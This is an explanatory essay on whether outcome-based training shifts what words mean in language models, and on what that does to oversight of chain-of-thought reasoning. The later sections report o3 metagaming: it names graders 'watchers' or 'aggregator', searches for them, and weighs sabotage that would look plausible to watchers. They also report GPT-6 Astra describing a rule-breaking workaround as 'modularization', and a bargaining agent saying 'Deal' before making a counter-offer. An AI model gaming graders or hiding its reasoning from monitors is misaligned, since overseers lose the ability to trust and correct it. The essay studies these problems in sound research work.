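In the experiments so far, people had at least a rough idea of what to look for, but in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) came across a use of an English word that they hadn't thought to test. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, Google's small open model. A model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and they trained only the new word's embedding. The training examples asked for "a [new word] answer" and gave one that was a single sentence long, so the new word came to work as a request for brevity.

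They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word. One suggestion, "lack", seemed odd to them, so they tested it by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model that had never been exposed to the invented word, cutting its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

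In further experiments, they measured how much of the effect of an invented word each suggested synonym could reproduce:

| What the invented word asks for | Gemma's synonym | Share of the intended change |
|---|---|---|
| a single sentence | statement | 86% |
| a single sentence | record | 0% |
| flattery | unrivaled | 25% |
| a refusal | nonfunctional | 44% |
| a wrong answer | tiny | 24% |

Across seven such words, the first synonym Gemma gave produced 25% of the intended change on average, while the invented words themselves produced 92%. Most of the synonyms had a rather weak effect, and "record" had none.

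The models respond to "lack" in a regular way that its dictionary entry wouldn't lead us to expect, whereas the potemkin results were failures at a task. But "give me a lack answer" isn't normal English, so there is no established human use for the models to depart from. A person given this request might also guess that the answer should lack something and keep it short. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of what was odd and didn't report asking other people. The experiment also doesn't suggest that Gemma misreads "a lack of evidence". A model may respond to the word as we expect in every sentence we would think to check and unexpectedly in one we wouldn't, much as quus gives the same answers as plus until the numbers get large.

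The experiment concerns how models *respond* to a word, whereas an overseer reads words that a model has written. In a chain of thought, a model reads its own earlier text as it continues, so its response to a word can affect what it writes next. If it writes "lack" in a plan, the word might influence its later steps in ways that a human reader wouldn't predict.

### The middle of a category and its edges

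An overseer usually depends on ordinary nouns and verbs. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined how models organise such words internally. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical 1,049 items were of their categories, 34 in all. A robin, for example, is a very typical bird, while a bandaid is hardly typical clothing.

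Shani and colleagues clustered the embeddings of these words from more than 40 open models by similarity and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement reached about 0.55 at each model's best layer. If the embeddings also followed human judgments of typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, but for most models the correlation between closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2.

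We can't conclude from this that the models mean something different by "bird", or that they use the word badly, because Shani and colleagues didn't test how the models use it. Two embeddings can be close for many reasons, including that the words often occur together. A model may store information about typical birds somewhere this measure doesn't reach, and still answer correctly that robins are more typical than penguins. The study also required direct access to the embeddings, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

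Their results suggest that a model and a person can sort most items the same way and still disagree about which are central and which are marginal. This could cause trouble for an overseer. She rarely needs help with a typical safe edit, such as a corrected spelling in a comment, but she does need the model to use "safe" as she would in marginal cases, where people themselves often disagree.

### Why learners might converge

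Learners do agree on how to use words, though Goodman's puzzle makes this surprising. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too few to choose among a million rules, so a baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. If the structure of the world accounts for much of this narrowing, a language model trained on descriptions of the same world might end up with similar candidates.

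Some of the evidence above supports this. The models that Shani and colleagues studied differed greatly in design and size, but all matched human categories better than chance. So did Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older and simpler methods that learn from which words appear near one another. Petridis and colleagues found that models from six companies order probability words as people do, and suggest that this ordering comes from patterns in the training text.

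However, models could come to use words as other models do but not as we do. The word "lack" shortened answers in both Gemma and Gemini, and most models tended to rate "unlikely" too high. An overseer who checks one model's reading of a word against another's wouldn't notice an oddity they share.

### What the natural latents theorem requires

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one learner's concepts must be translatable into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each also uses a *latent*, a quantity that they don't observe but that explains what they do observe. Call these Λ_A and Λ_B. The theorem involves three conditions:

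1. *Agreement.* Alice and Bob give every possible combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
2. *Mediation.* Each latent fully explains the connection between the observations. For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ says nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
3. *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose the first two conditions hold. Then Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also meets the third condition. A latent that meets both the second and third conditions is called a *natural latent*.

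Their main example is temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of gas in a sealed container. We can estimate the temperature very accurately from either region alone, and given the temperature, the two states are almost independent. If Bob has some quantity that explains why the two regions are alike, we can calculate the temperature from it, even if he has never heard of temperature.

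By mediation, Bob's latent contains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since she can work it out from either observation. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing from hearing it again. For his latent to determine Alice's even then, X₁ alone must determine hers, and the same goes for X₂.

The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. The two batches nearly always give the same result. After seeing one batch, the uncertainty left about the other's result is 0.058 bits on average, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can predict Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

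### How far do real systems meet the conditions?

Wentworth and Lorell don't test the theorem on real networks, but they mention earlier findings as signs that convergence is common. One such finding is that networks contain many concepts people can recognise. Each of the theorem's conditions is doubtful for the coding agent's word "safe".

Agreement is the most demanding condition, because it covers every possible observation, including those nobody has made yet. If Alice and Bob agree that fully, they agree about 57 + 68 and about future emeralds. The theorem therefore limits how differently two learners can represent the same predictions, which was Quine's problem, but it assumes that Goodman's problem doesn't arise. Relaxing the condition slightly wouldn't help an overseer. If only one edit in 10,000 is of a kind nobody has checked, two learners can agree almost perfectly overall and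 still disagree completely about edits of that kind. Further training can make agreement less likely, since it may reward a model for something other than predicting what people observe.

Redundancy holds well for some concepts. We can tell which programming language a program is in from almost any few lines of it, and we can infer the presence of a dog from either its bark or its paw print. Redundancy often fails for harm. A single line of an edit may copy card numbers into a public log, while every other line looks exactly as it would in a harmless edit. Someone who sees only the other lines, or only the test results, can't work out that the edit is dangerous. In such a case, harmlessness is not a natural latent over those observations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has any equivalent of our concept.

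Mediation also requires a latent to explain everything that connects the two observations. Knowing the programming language doesn't explain why two parts of a program use the same variable names, so the language alone fails this condition. A latent that also covered the names would be much more complicated than the word "Python". Approximate versions of the conditions may hold for many everyday concepts, but someone would have to measure this in actual models.

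Even if all three conditions held for harm, the theorem would show only that the agent's internal state contains the information about harm. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents would still have to work out which words stand for which latents. The coding agent could internally distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones as well as any engineer does, and still write "the change is safe" whenever the tests pass.

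## What happened when early language agents were rewarded only for results?

Even if an agent has an internal state that matches our concept of harm, something has to keep the word "harmful" tied to that state. Imitating human text does this at first. From 2017 to 2021, several research groups took networks that had learned some English by imitation, rewarded them for succeeding at a task, and recorded what happened to their English. These networks were tiny compared with today's language models (two had fewer than three million adjustable numbers each), and their English was often already poor before the rewards began. So we can't infer from these experiments how often words change meaning in current models, but they show how it can happen and what helped prevent it.

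### A game with two words

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Mike Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a very small signalling game, of the kind the philosopher David Lewis studied in his 1969 book on convention. An instructor sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who can't see the shape, reads the message and pushes a button. They each earn 1 point if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and nothing otherwise.

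Write i for the probability that the instructor sends the message an English speaker would send, and e for the probability that the executor pushes the button the message names. The executor pushes the right button if both of them follow English, but also if neither does, because the two departures cancel out:

expected reward = i·e + (1 − i)·(1 − e)

| Instructor's code | Executor's code | i | e | Expected reward |
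|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| swapped | swapped | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| English | swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| swapped | English | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the swapped code, "push red" gets the executor to push blue. The pair earns the same reward as with English, so reward alone can make the partners agree on a code but can't make them keep the English meanings. Unlike Putnam's reshuffled interpretations, the swapped code would mislead an overseer, who would expect the wrong button every time.

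The pair's starting point determines which code it ends up with. A small increase in i changes the reward in proportion to 2e − 1, and a small increase in e changes it in proportion to 2i − 1. Training therefore moves each partner towards English if the other follows English more than half the time, and away from it otherwise. Adding the two slopes gives 2(i + e − 1), so the sum i + e grows if it starts above 1 and shrinks if it starts below. Jacob and colleagues prove that both partners end up with the swapped code if the sum starts below 1. For example, if the executor starts out reading messages correctly 70% of the time but the instructor sends the right message only 20% of the time, the sum is 0.9, and the executor stops reading English correctly.

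### Bots that bargained

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind at Facebook. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people bargained over a few books, hats and balls. Each person valued the items differently, couldn't see the other's values, and scored nothing if they failed to agree. A network learned to imitate these conversations and then practised bargaining against another network for points.

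When training changed both networks, their text moved away from English. Facebook wrote at the time that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to* takes its title from one agent's message. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the study, explained in The Independent that an agent might come to repeat "the" five times to mean it wanted five copies of an item. The press treated this as alarming, but Fortune (2026) describes the headlines as misleading. Much like the pair in the signalling game, the agents had no incentive to keep to English.

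The researchers prevented most of this by keeping one of the networks fixed during training, so that it continued to use English as people had, and by adding a round of imitation after every four rounds of reward. The reward-trained agent beat the imitation-only one by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, and few of the people who bargained with the agents seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

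The strongest version of the agent, which also planned ahead by simulating its partner's replies, often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent used these words to make its offer more likely to succeed, because in the human conversations they usually came at the end, when hardly anyone bargained further. Someone who read "Deal" in its ordinary English sense would wrongly expect the agent to accept.

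### English in form only

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used a task that made such changes measurable. One network translated French photo captions into English, and a second translated the English into German. Both were first trained on a collection of translated talks. Further training rewarded the first network when the second gave the correct German sentence a high probability, and trained the second to produce that sentence from whatever English it received. The reward didn't depend on the English in any other way.

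Lee and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One trained network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". For a photograph of a child on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the other network translated this into a correct German sentence about a child sitting on a rock. Nothing in the training text connected punks with children, so the two networks must have developed this usage between them.

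To keep the text English, the researchers added a second reward, based on the probability a separate language model assigned to each sentence. This raised the English score to 21.6. But the language model was given neither the French caption nor the photograph, so any fluent sentence would earn this reward. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent that should report two elephants and a lion writes that democracy is a political system.

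They then added a reward for meaning, which was higher when an image-matching network could connect the English sentence with the right photograph. With both extra rewards, the English score reached 23.7 and the German score 27.9. A gain of two points for the photographs sounds small, but BLEU gives as much credit for matching "the" as for matching "child". Lee and colleagues also counted how often the network produced the same word as the human translator, this time on sentences from the talks:

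| Kind of word | Task reward only | With language model | With language model and photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The language model restored the small words that make a sentence look English, but hardly helped with nouns and verbs and made adjectives worse. Verbs and adjectives improved mostly when the photographs were added. Exact matching counts a good synonym as a miss, so these figures understate how much meaning survived. Photographs without the language model raised the English score only slightly, to 14.2. Lee and colleagues found no swaps like "punk" when they used both.

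### Private meanings in good English

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had a speaker network describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. They distinguish three kinds of drift. In *semantic drift*, words change meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree". In *structural drift*, the text stops being grammatical. In *pragmatic drift*, the listener takes a message differently from how a person would.

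They measured pragmatic drift by giving the same speakers' messages to people. Guessing would be right half the time:

| How the speaker learned | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, with no English beforehand | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions, then task reward | 82% | 62% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Task reward for choosing among sentences from a fixed captioning network | 83% | 86% |

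The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to people. Ranking these speakers by how well the networks performed together would have put them in nearly the wrong order. The last speaker did best with people because the reward couldn't alter the network that produced its sentences. This kind of restriction can still fail, though, since the speaker that called the ground a "tree" also chose among sentences from a fixed network.

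Lazaridou and colleagues then let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose a caption, its listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training could also change how both networks processed the images, the listener's success rate rose to 96%, while people's fell to 88%.

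In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", although Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess, but the listener picked the right scene. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the networks had given the sentence an extra meaning, such as that the hat was yellow or the image was darker. Luck could explain that round, but probably not the listener's whole lead over people. Checking these messages for grammar, or even for truth, would have found nothing wrong. People still understood most of them well enough to choose correctly, so the private meanings supplemented the ordinary ones more than they replaced them.

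### What kept the meanings in place

Since a speaker and listener can drift away from ordinary language together, one remedy is to stop the listener from adapting. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions, froze it, and used its choices to reward the speakers. When they retrained four speakers this way, three did one to six percentage points better with people, and one did three points worse.

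Jacob and colleagues instead give the executor in the signalling game a second instructor with its own task, in which the executor must push blue for a triangle and red for a square. Suppose both instructors start by sending "push blue" for most triangles. The instructor whose task requires red for a triangle then pulls the executor towards reading "push blue" as red, while the other pulls it equally hard towards the English reading. The pulls cancel out, so the executor keeps its reading while the instructors adapt to it. Jacob and colleagues prove that if the executor follows English more than half the time at the start, it never drifts, however badly the instructors begin. The proof assumes that both instructors begin with the same habits and that a single number describes each agent's behaviour.

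They tested the idea on MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor network gives commands such as "attack with dragon" and an executor network moves the army. Both networks first learned to imitate people from records of 5,392 games, then trained to win. The instructor could choose only from 500 common commands that people had written, so its English couldn't become ungrammatical. Even so, the executor began to interpret some commands differently, and "swordman" moved towards meaning a spearman. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that misread the command won more often.

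There was less drift when one executor served instructors in three versions of the game, where different units were strong. For each type of unit, Jacob and colleagues estimated how likely the executor was to build something other than what the command named. These probabilities added up to 2.98 after training on one version and 1.98 after training on three, a reduction of about a third. Under the theorem, there would be no drift at all in the simple game. When paired with an instructor that still used commands as people had, the shared executor won 60.7% of games, compared with 48.4% for the executor trained on one version. But it also won more when each executor played with its own instructor, 76.5% compared with 65.7%, so much of that advantage may just be better play.

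Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, went back to translating from French through English to German. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current French-to-English network, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher together with its German-writing partner for task success, for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher translate French sentences into English.
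4. Train the student for just 200 steps to imitate those translations, and let its partner adjust.

The idea is that a short period of imitation passes on the teacher's regular habits and loses many of its odd ones. To check the meaning of the English, Lu and colleagues had another network use it to pick the right photograph out of 20, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time:

| Training | German score | English score | Right photograph |
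|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task reward | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Task reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Task reward plus imitation of human translations | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German and kept the English about as good as it had been, which wasn't very good. It had to continue throughout training. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and trained on the task reward alone, the English soon deteriorated while the German kept improving. Later that year, Lu, Singhal and colleagues' *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) combined seeded iterated learning with imitation of human translations, because imitation could break down late in training and seeded iterated learning fitted human text less well.

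These results suggest that constraints on a language's form preserve that form, but that preserving meaning takes something more. In most of the experiments, this was a connection to the world, such as photographs, or to other users of the language, such as a listener trained on human captions or several instructors. Seeded iterated learning preserved meaning without photographs or extra users, but its student learned which English sentence to write for each French one, so it was imitating how the teacher used English. The language model in Lee and colleagues' experiment scored the English sentence alone. Similarly, a reward for fluent English would not stop the coding agent from writing "safe" whenever the tests pass.

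### Words that a model only reads

Reward can also affect how a model represents words it only reads. Gruppi, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in text games, where a player reads a description and chooses an action from a list. A pretrained language model, RoBERTa or ALBERT, turned each description into numbers, and a second network used those numbers to choose an action. In some runs, the researchers used the game's rewards to train only the second network, and in others they trained the language model as well.

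An agent can do quite well in such games without understanding what the words mean. In a set of household games, an agent that received each description as an arbitrary code scored 0.58 out of 1, while an agent that used an unchanged RoBERTa language model scored 0.70. When the games used unfamiliar words, their scores were 0.15 and 0.53. So high scores on familiar games were little evidence that an agent would cope with new words.

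When training changed the language model too, its representation of "bloody axe" moved towards "kitchen" in the adventure game *Zork 1*, because the two appear close together in a part of the game that earns points. Gruppi and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, so the plot alone is weak evidence. But the agents with altered language models also did worse when the researchers paraphrased the game's text or replaced words with synonyms, while those with unchanged models scored about as well as before. The altered agents scored lower even on the original games, perhaps partly because the representations fed to the action-choosing network kept changing.

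In these games, freezing the language model protected its word meanings and gave better results. But in the translation game, freezing led to worse German translations. When Lee and colleagues froze the French-to-English network, its English score stayed at 27.2, but the German score reached only 22.4, compared with 27.9 when the network could change under both extra rewards.

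## Have words changed meaning in today's reasoning models?

Unlike the networks in these experiments, which knew little English, today's reasoning models already write excellent English when outcome-based training begins. The most direct evidence that their words still change meaning comes from OpenAI's metagaming study, which compares versions of o3 saved at successive points in its training.

### New names for the grader

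OpenAI trained o3 to solve problems before giving it any safety training, and the study covers part of that first phase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found places in o3's reasoning where "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" seemed to mean whatever would check or score its work. They sorted the uses of these words, and of "reward", by whether each referred to something inside or outside the story in the prompt. For example, a manager in the story who might read a falsified log is inside it, while a program that scores o3's behaviour after the test is outside.

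They did this for several versions of the model and pooled the results from five tests for deceptive behaviour. Early versions rarely used these words, but later versions used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2025), quotes a passage in which o3 considers sabotaging a task but aims to "appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests".

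Some invented figures show how such a change affects a reader. Suppose an early version writes "aggregator" ten times and a late version writes it 200 times:

| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to something inside the story | 8 | 50 |
| Refers to something outside the story | 2 | 150 |
| How often a reader who assumes the inside sense is wrong | 20% | 75% |

In this example, the model has added a second use of the word while keeping the first, which has also become more common. A reader can't tell the two uses apart by their spelling.

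A word can also refer to something new without changing its meaning. If a colleague starts talking more about her boss, more of her uses of "she" will refer to the boss, but "she" means what it always did. o3 did start talking more about being tested. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. "Watchers" may be a similar case, since in ordinary English anyone who checks on you is a watcher. The case for a change in meaning is stronger for "scoreboard" and "aggregator". A scoreboard displays scores and doesn't award them, and most readers would take an aggregator to be a program that collects data.

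The talk about graders seems to be more than a verbal habit. As training went on, o3 also searched its working environment more often for a grader it assumed was there. In another test, the researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would stop its deployment. Its talk of evaluation increased over training. It did not increase when they reversed the rule, so that a score *below* the threshold would stop deployment. A mere habit should have increased in both versions. These results concern o3's talk of oversight in general, though, not the three odd words.

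An overseer who mistook one sense for the other would expect the wrong behaviour on other tasks. For example, when o3 writes that the aggregator compares only totals, it may be referring to a program in the story, in which case the belief should affect only what o3 does in that story. But if o3 is describing how it thinks graders work, the same belief could affect its behaviour in every test it takes.

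Even the word "evaluation" may not mean quite the same thing in o3's reasoning as it does to us. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used contrasting examples to find a direction in the model's internal state that should separate being evaluated from being deployed, and pushed the model along it. If o3's behaviour depended on that distinction, pushing one way should have improved its behaviour and pushing the other way should have made it worse. The results were mixed, and in some tests pushing in *either* direction removed the misaligned actions. They took this as support for their view that "evaluation versus deployment" is the wrong concept for this model. But a strong push in either direction might disrupt a complicated deception, or the examples might have been a poor match for a concept that o3 does have.

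### Why a word count misses them

Schoen and colleagues had already looked for odd vocabulary in a 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research study of scheming. They compared each word's frequency in the models' reasoning with its frequency in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the reasoning. "Disclaim" and "illusions" also stood out.

A count like this doesn't separate a word's different meanings. If a model wrote "scoreboard" as often as people do, but always meant its grader, the ratio would be 1, and both the word and the sentences around it would look normal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that they needed extensive manual review to spot "watchers" and the others, whereas anyone can see that something is wrong when a model writes "disclaim" ten times in a row.

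The conspicuous words have sometimes shifted in meaning too, but only slightly. In one transcript from the 2025 study, o3 writes that a rule "overshadows user instruction" because developers outrank users. A reader can tell from the sentence that "overshadows" means "overrides". In another, "They disclaim" introduces a statement that models won't be deployed if they do too well at physics. "Disclaim" ordinarily means "deny", but here it seems to mean "announce".

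The same words also appear outside sentences, in strings such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow". Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, asked o3 to think about a similar string until it worked out the meaning. o3 tried ciphers and synonyms, then began producing the string, at one point 14 times in a row, without noticing the connection to the question it was trying to answer.

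This suggests that o3 can't define these words. Schoen replied that a model might still be able to use words in its reasoning that it can't interpret in a question. People also use many words correctly without being able to define them. But if the words had a settled meaning, we would expect o3 to interpret them at least a little better than we can.

### Does the strange text do any work?

1a3orn suggests testing this by removing the strange words and measuring how much worse the model does. If the words belong to a more efficient language that the model has developed for thinking, its performance should fall a great deal. If they are accidents, such as a pointless repetition that training reinforced because it happened to follow good reasoning, removing them should hurt performance slightly or not at all.

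1a3orn describes a third possibility, in which the words mean nothing but are still useful. A person stuck on a problem may go for a walk to get out of a rut, and a model might write nonsense to get away from approaches that have failed. Removing the nonsense would then make the model do worse, so a drop in performance is evidence that the text helps the model, but not that the text means anything.

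Arun Jose tried removing illegible text from models' reasoning for *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Sullivan and Koller report that this considerably harmed performance, and they infer that the text is legible to the model even if it isn't to us. Jose was more cautious in a comment on 1a3orn's essay. He thought the odd words probably weren't part of the reasoning but might still help, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. He also pointed out that a model may do worse because text without its usual words is unfamiliar to it.

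Jose's measurements of *how often* reasoning is illegible turned out to have a more basic problem. He had GPT-4o score the reasoning of several models, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 4.30, and some of its reasoning was as strange as "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts". But Jose had reached R1 through a service that passes requests on to companies hosting open models, and a company called Targon had answered them. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with another host, Novita, using the same 100 difficult science questions and the same judge:

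| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (the rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Reasoning that scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

R1's reasoning was easier to read and its answers were more often correct when Novita ran the model than when Targon did. The difference was greatest where Targon's reasoning was worst. On questions where that reasoning averaged 7 or higher, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Targon had therefore probably set the model up incorrectly. If so, most of R1's gibberish came from a fault in running the model and not from anything it had learned, so it isn't any kind of language drift.

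Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and agreed that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still finds some of its results interesting, including those suggesting that models get some use out of illegible text. Such text could help a model more than writing nothing, even if clear reasoning would help more, and nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun didn't test this. Jose had also sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions. Overall, legibility barely correlated with correctness, though on many individual questions the model did better, or worse, when its reasoning was clearer. He suspects that his results for the Qwen models depend less on the host, but he isn't confident.

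*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and questions using a language model to judge legibility. Different judges scored the same reasoning inconsistently, and a judge may mark down Chinese words that make sense in context. In a further experiment, the same researcher gave the Qwen model QwQ complete chains of thought and had it answer from them. The less legible ones led to more correct answers, but this effect disappeared after controlling for length. Perhaps the longer chains of thought were both harder to read and more useful.

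None of these experiments examined how a model used a particular word. Even a perfect measure of legibility would rate "the scoreboard won't notice" as highly legible.

### Odd style, ordinary meanings

Some changes in models' language are easy to measure but give little evidence about meaning. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, according to OpenAI's system card, which reports the model's safety tests. That is about 34 times the rate for GPT-5 (0.016%). The rate for a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%.

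Apollo found that these non-English words often made sense as substitutes for English ones. If a model uses the Russian word for "file" to refer to a file in an English sentence, the word hasn't changed meaning, and an overseer who can't read Russian can have it translated. Sullivan and Koller aren't sure that mixing languages counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too. Apollo also found more of these words when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, where it is less clear that they mean anything.

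Models also drop words, as people do in notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reproduces reasoning by the earlier model GPT-5.5 that begins "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction". The grammar is poor, but every word has its usual meaning.

1a3orn examined clipped writing like this in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training penalised long reasoning and so might have encouraged a more compact private language. The model was probably imitating human shorthand instead, because its abbreviations didn't reduce the number of tokens. In puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it shortened the names, writing "Dg" for "Dog", for example. But "Dog" is a single token for this model and "Dg" is two. One passage of 92 tokens would have taken only 89 with the names written out in full.

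Users of Anthropic's Claude models have a related complaint about "Claudish", the peculiar prose in which Claude often writes. Sullivan and Koller take an example from an online Claudish-to-English translator:

| Claudish | Plain English |
|---|---|
| Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land. | Only owners can merge. |

Some users have also told models to write only in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English. The complaint is understandable, but the words in this example haven't changed meaning. Programmers already say "land" a change to mean merge it, and a reader can work out "owner-gated" from its parts and correctly expect the system to refuse a merge by anyone but the owner. Other Claudish words could have shifted in meaning, and a translator might then hide the shift by replacing a word the model uses in its own way with a familiar English one.

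Claudish also isn't good evidence about outcome-based training, because developers train a model's answers partly for how they read. If Claude's answers are hard to follow, that style training might be the cause.

In one set of tests, GPT-6 Astra got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a rule. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tended to say explicitly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code modularization (dividing a program into separate parts). OpenAI calls this "mildly euphemistic framing" and says it isn't necessarily a deliberate attempt to obscure the reasoning.

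The word "modularization" may have kept its usual meaning for Astra, even though a reader who sees it won't expect a broken rule. If the workaround really does move code into a separate part, the description is true and misleads only by leaving out that the workaround breaks a rule. Similarly, a manager who calls layoffs "restructuring" hasn't changed what "restructuring" means. To show that the meaning had shifted for Astra, we would need cases where it uses "modularization" for a workaround that doesn't divide anything up.

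Euphemism also accounted for only a small part of why Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in monitorability to shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs.

### Is drift the default?

Schoen has argued in online discussions that outcome-based training shifts the meanings of words unless the developer acts to prevent it. Schoen's evidence includes the changes in o3, the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex, and models from other companies, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixes languages. Schoen also cites a report from Meta on a coding model. Meta found that gibberish usually lowers a model's reward and so becomes rarer at first, but can increase later if some attempts that contain it succeed.

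Schoen thinks models are more likely to write like someone making hurried notes to themselves, which slowly become unreadable to anyone else, than to invent an alien language. Schoen also thinks easy remedies probably exist, but doubts companies will be disciplined enough to use them.

nostalgebraist answers that o3 is an outlier. In nostalgebraist's experience, the reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models is much closer to ordinary English, although some of these models are more capable than o3 and have probably had more outcome-based training. On this view, such training could leave a model's reasoning legible or illegible, depending on how the model already reasoned when the training began and on details of the setup.

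1a3orn largely agrees, and suspects that OpenAI trained later models on o3's reasoning. If so, GPT-5 may have inherited the strange words in its reasoning from o3, in which case they aren't independent evidence. 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised if models gave words like "watchers" a slightly special sense, but says that bored nine-year-olds can do more than that in five minutes.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn mostly discuss how readable the reasoning is, but a word can change meaning while the text stays readable. So the fact that Gemini's reasoning looks like ordinary English is weak evidence that its words have kept their meanings. Finding out would require sorting Gemini's uses of particular words at successive points in training, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for o3. 1a3orn is right that a few special terms don't make a new language, but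 an overseer may rely on one of those terms.

nostalgebraist's objection to the way Schoen argues is stronger. When a model's reasoning is illegible, Schoen counts it as evidence for drift. When it is legible, Schoen says that the developer may have trained on the reasoning to keep it that way. Outsiders usually can't check this, so it is hard to see what observation could count against the claim. The claim does make a prediction about models whose reasoning nobody has trained directly, but we need to know which models those are.

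More recent evidence from OpenAI doesn't settle whether words have changed meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased during the training of models newer than o3, and OpenAI found a slight increase during Astra's training, which varied with the kind of task. These findings concern what the models reason about, and a model could reason about its grader at length while still using the word "grader" in its ordinary sense.

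### What else shaped the reasoning

Most of o3's repetitions apparently came from OpenAI's safety training, which followed the outcome-based training. Schoen compared transcripts from before and after the safety training and found that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in the earlier ones. The result surprised Schoen. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, which one might expect to make a model's reasoning tidier.

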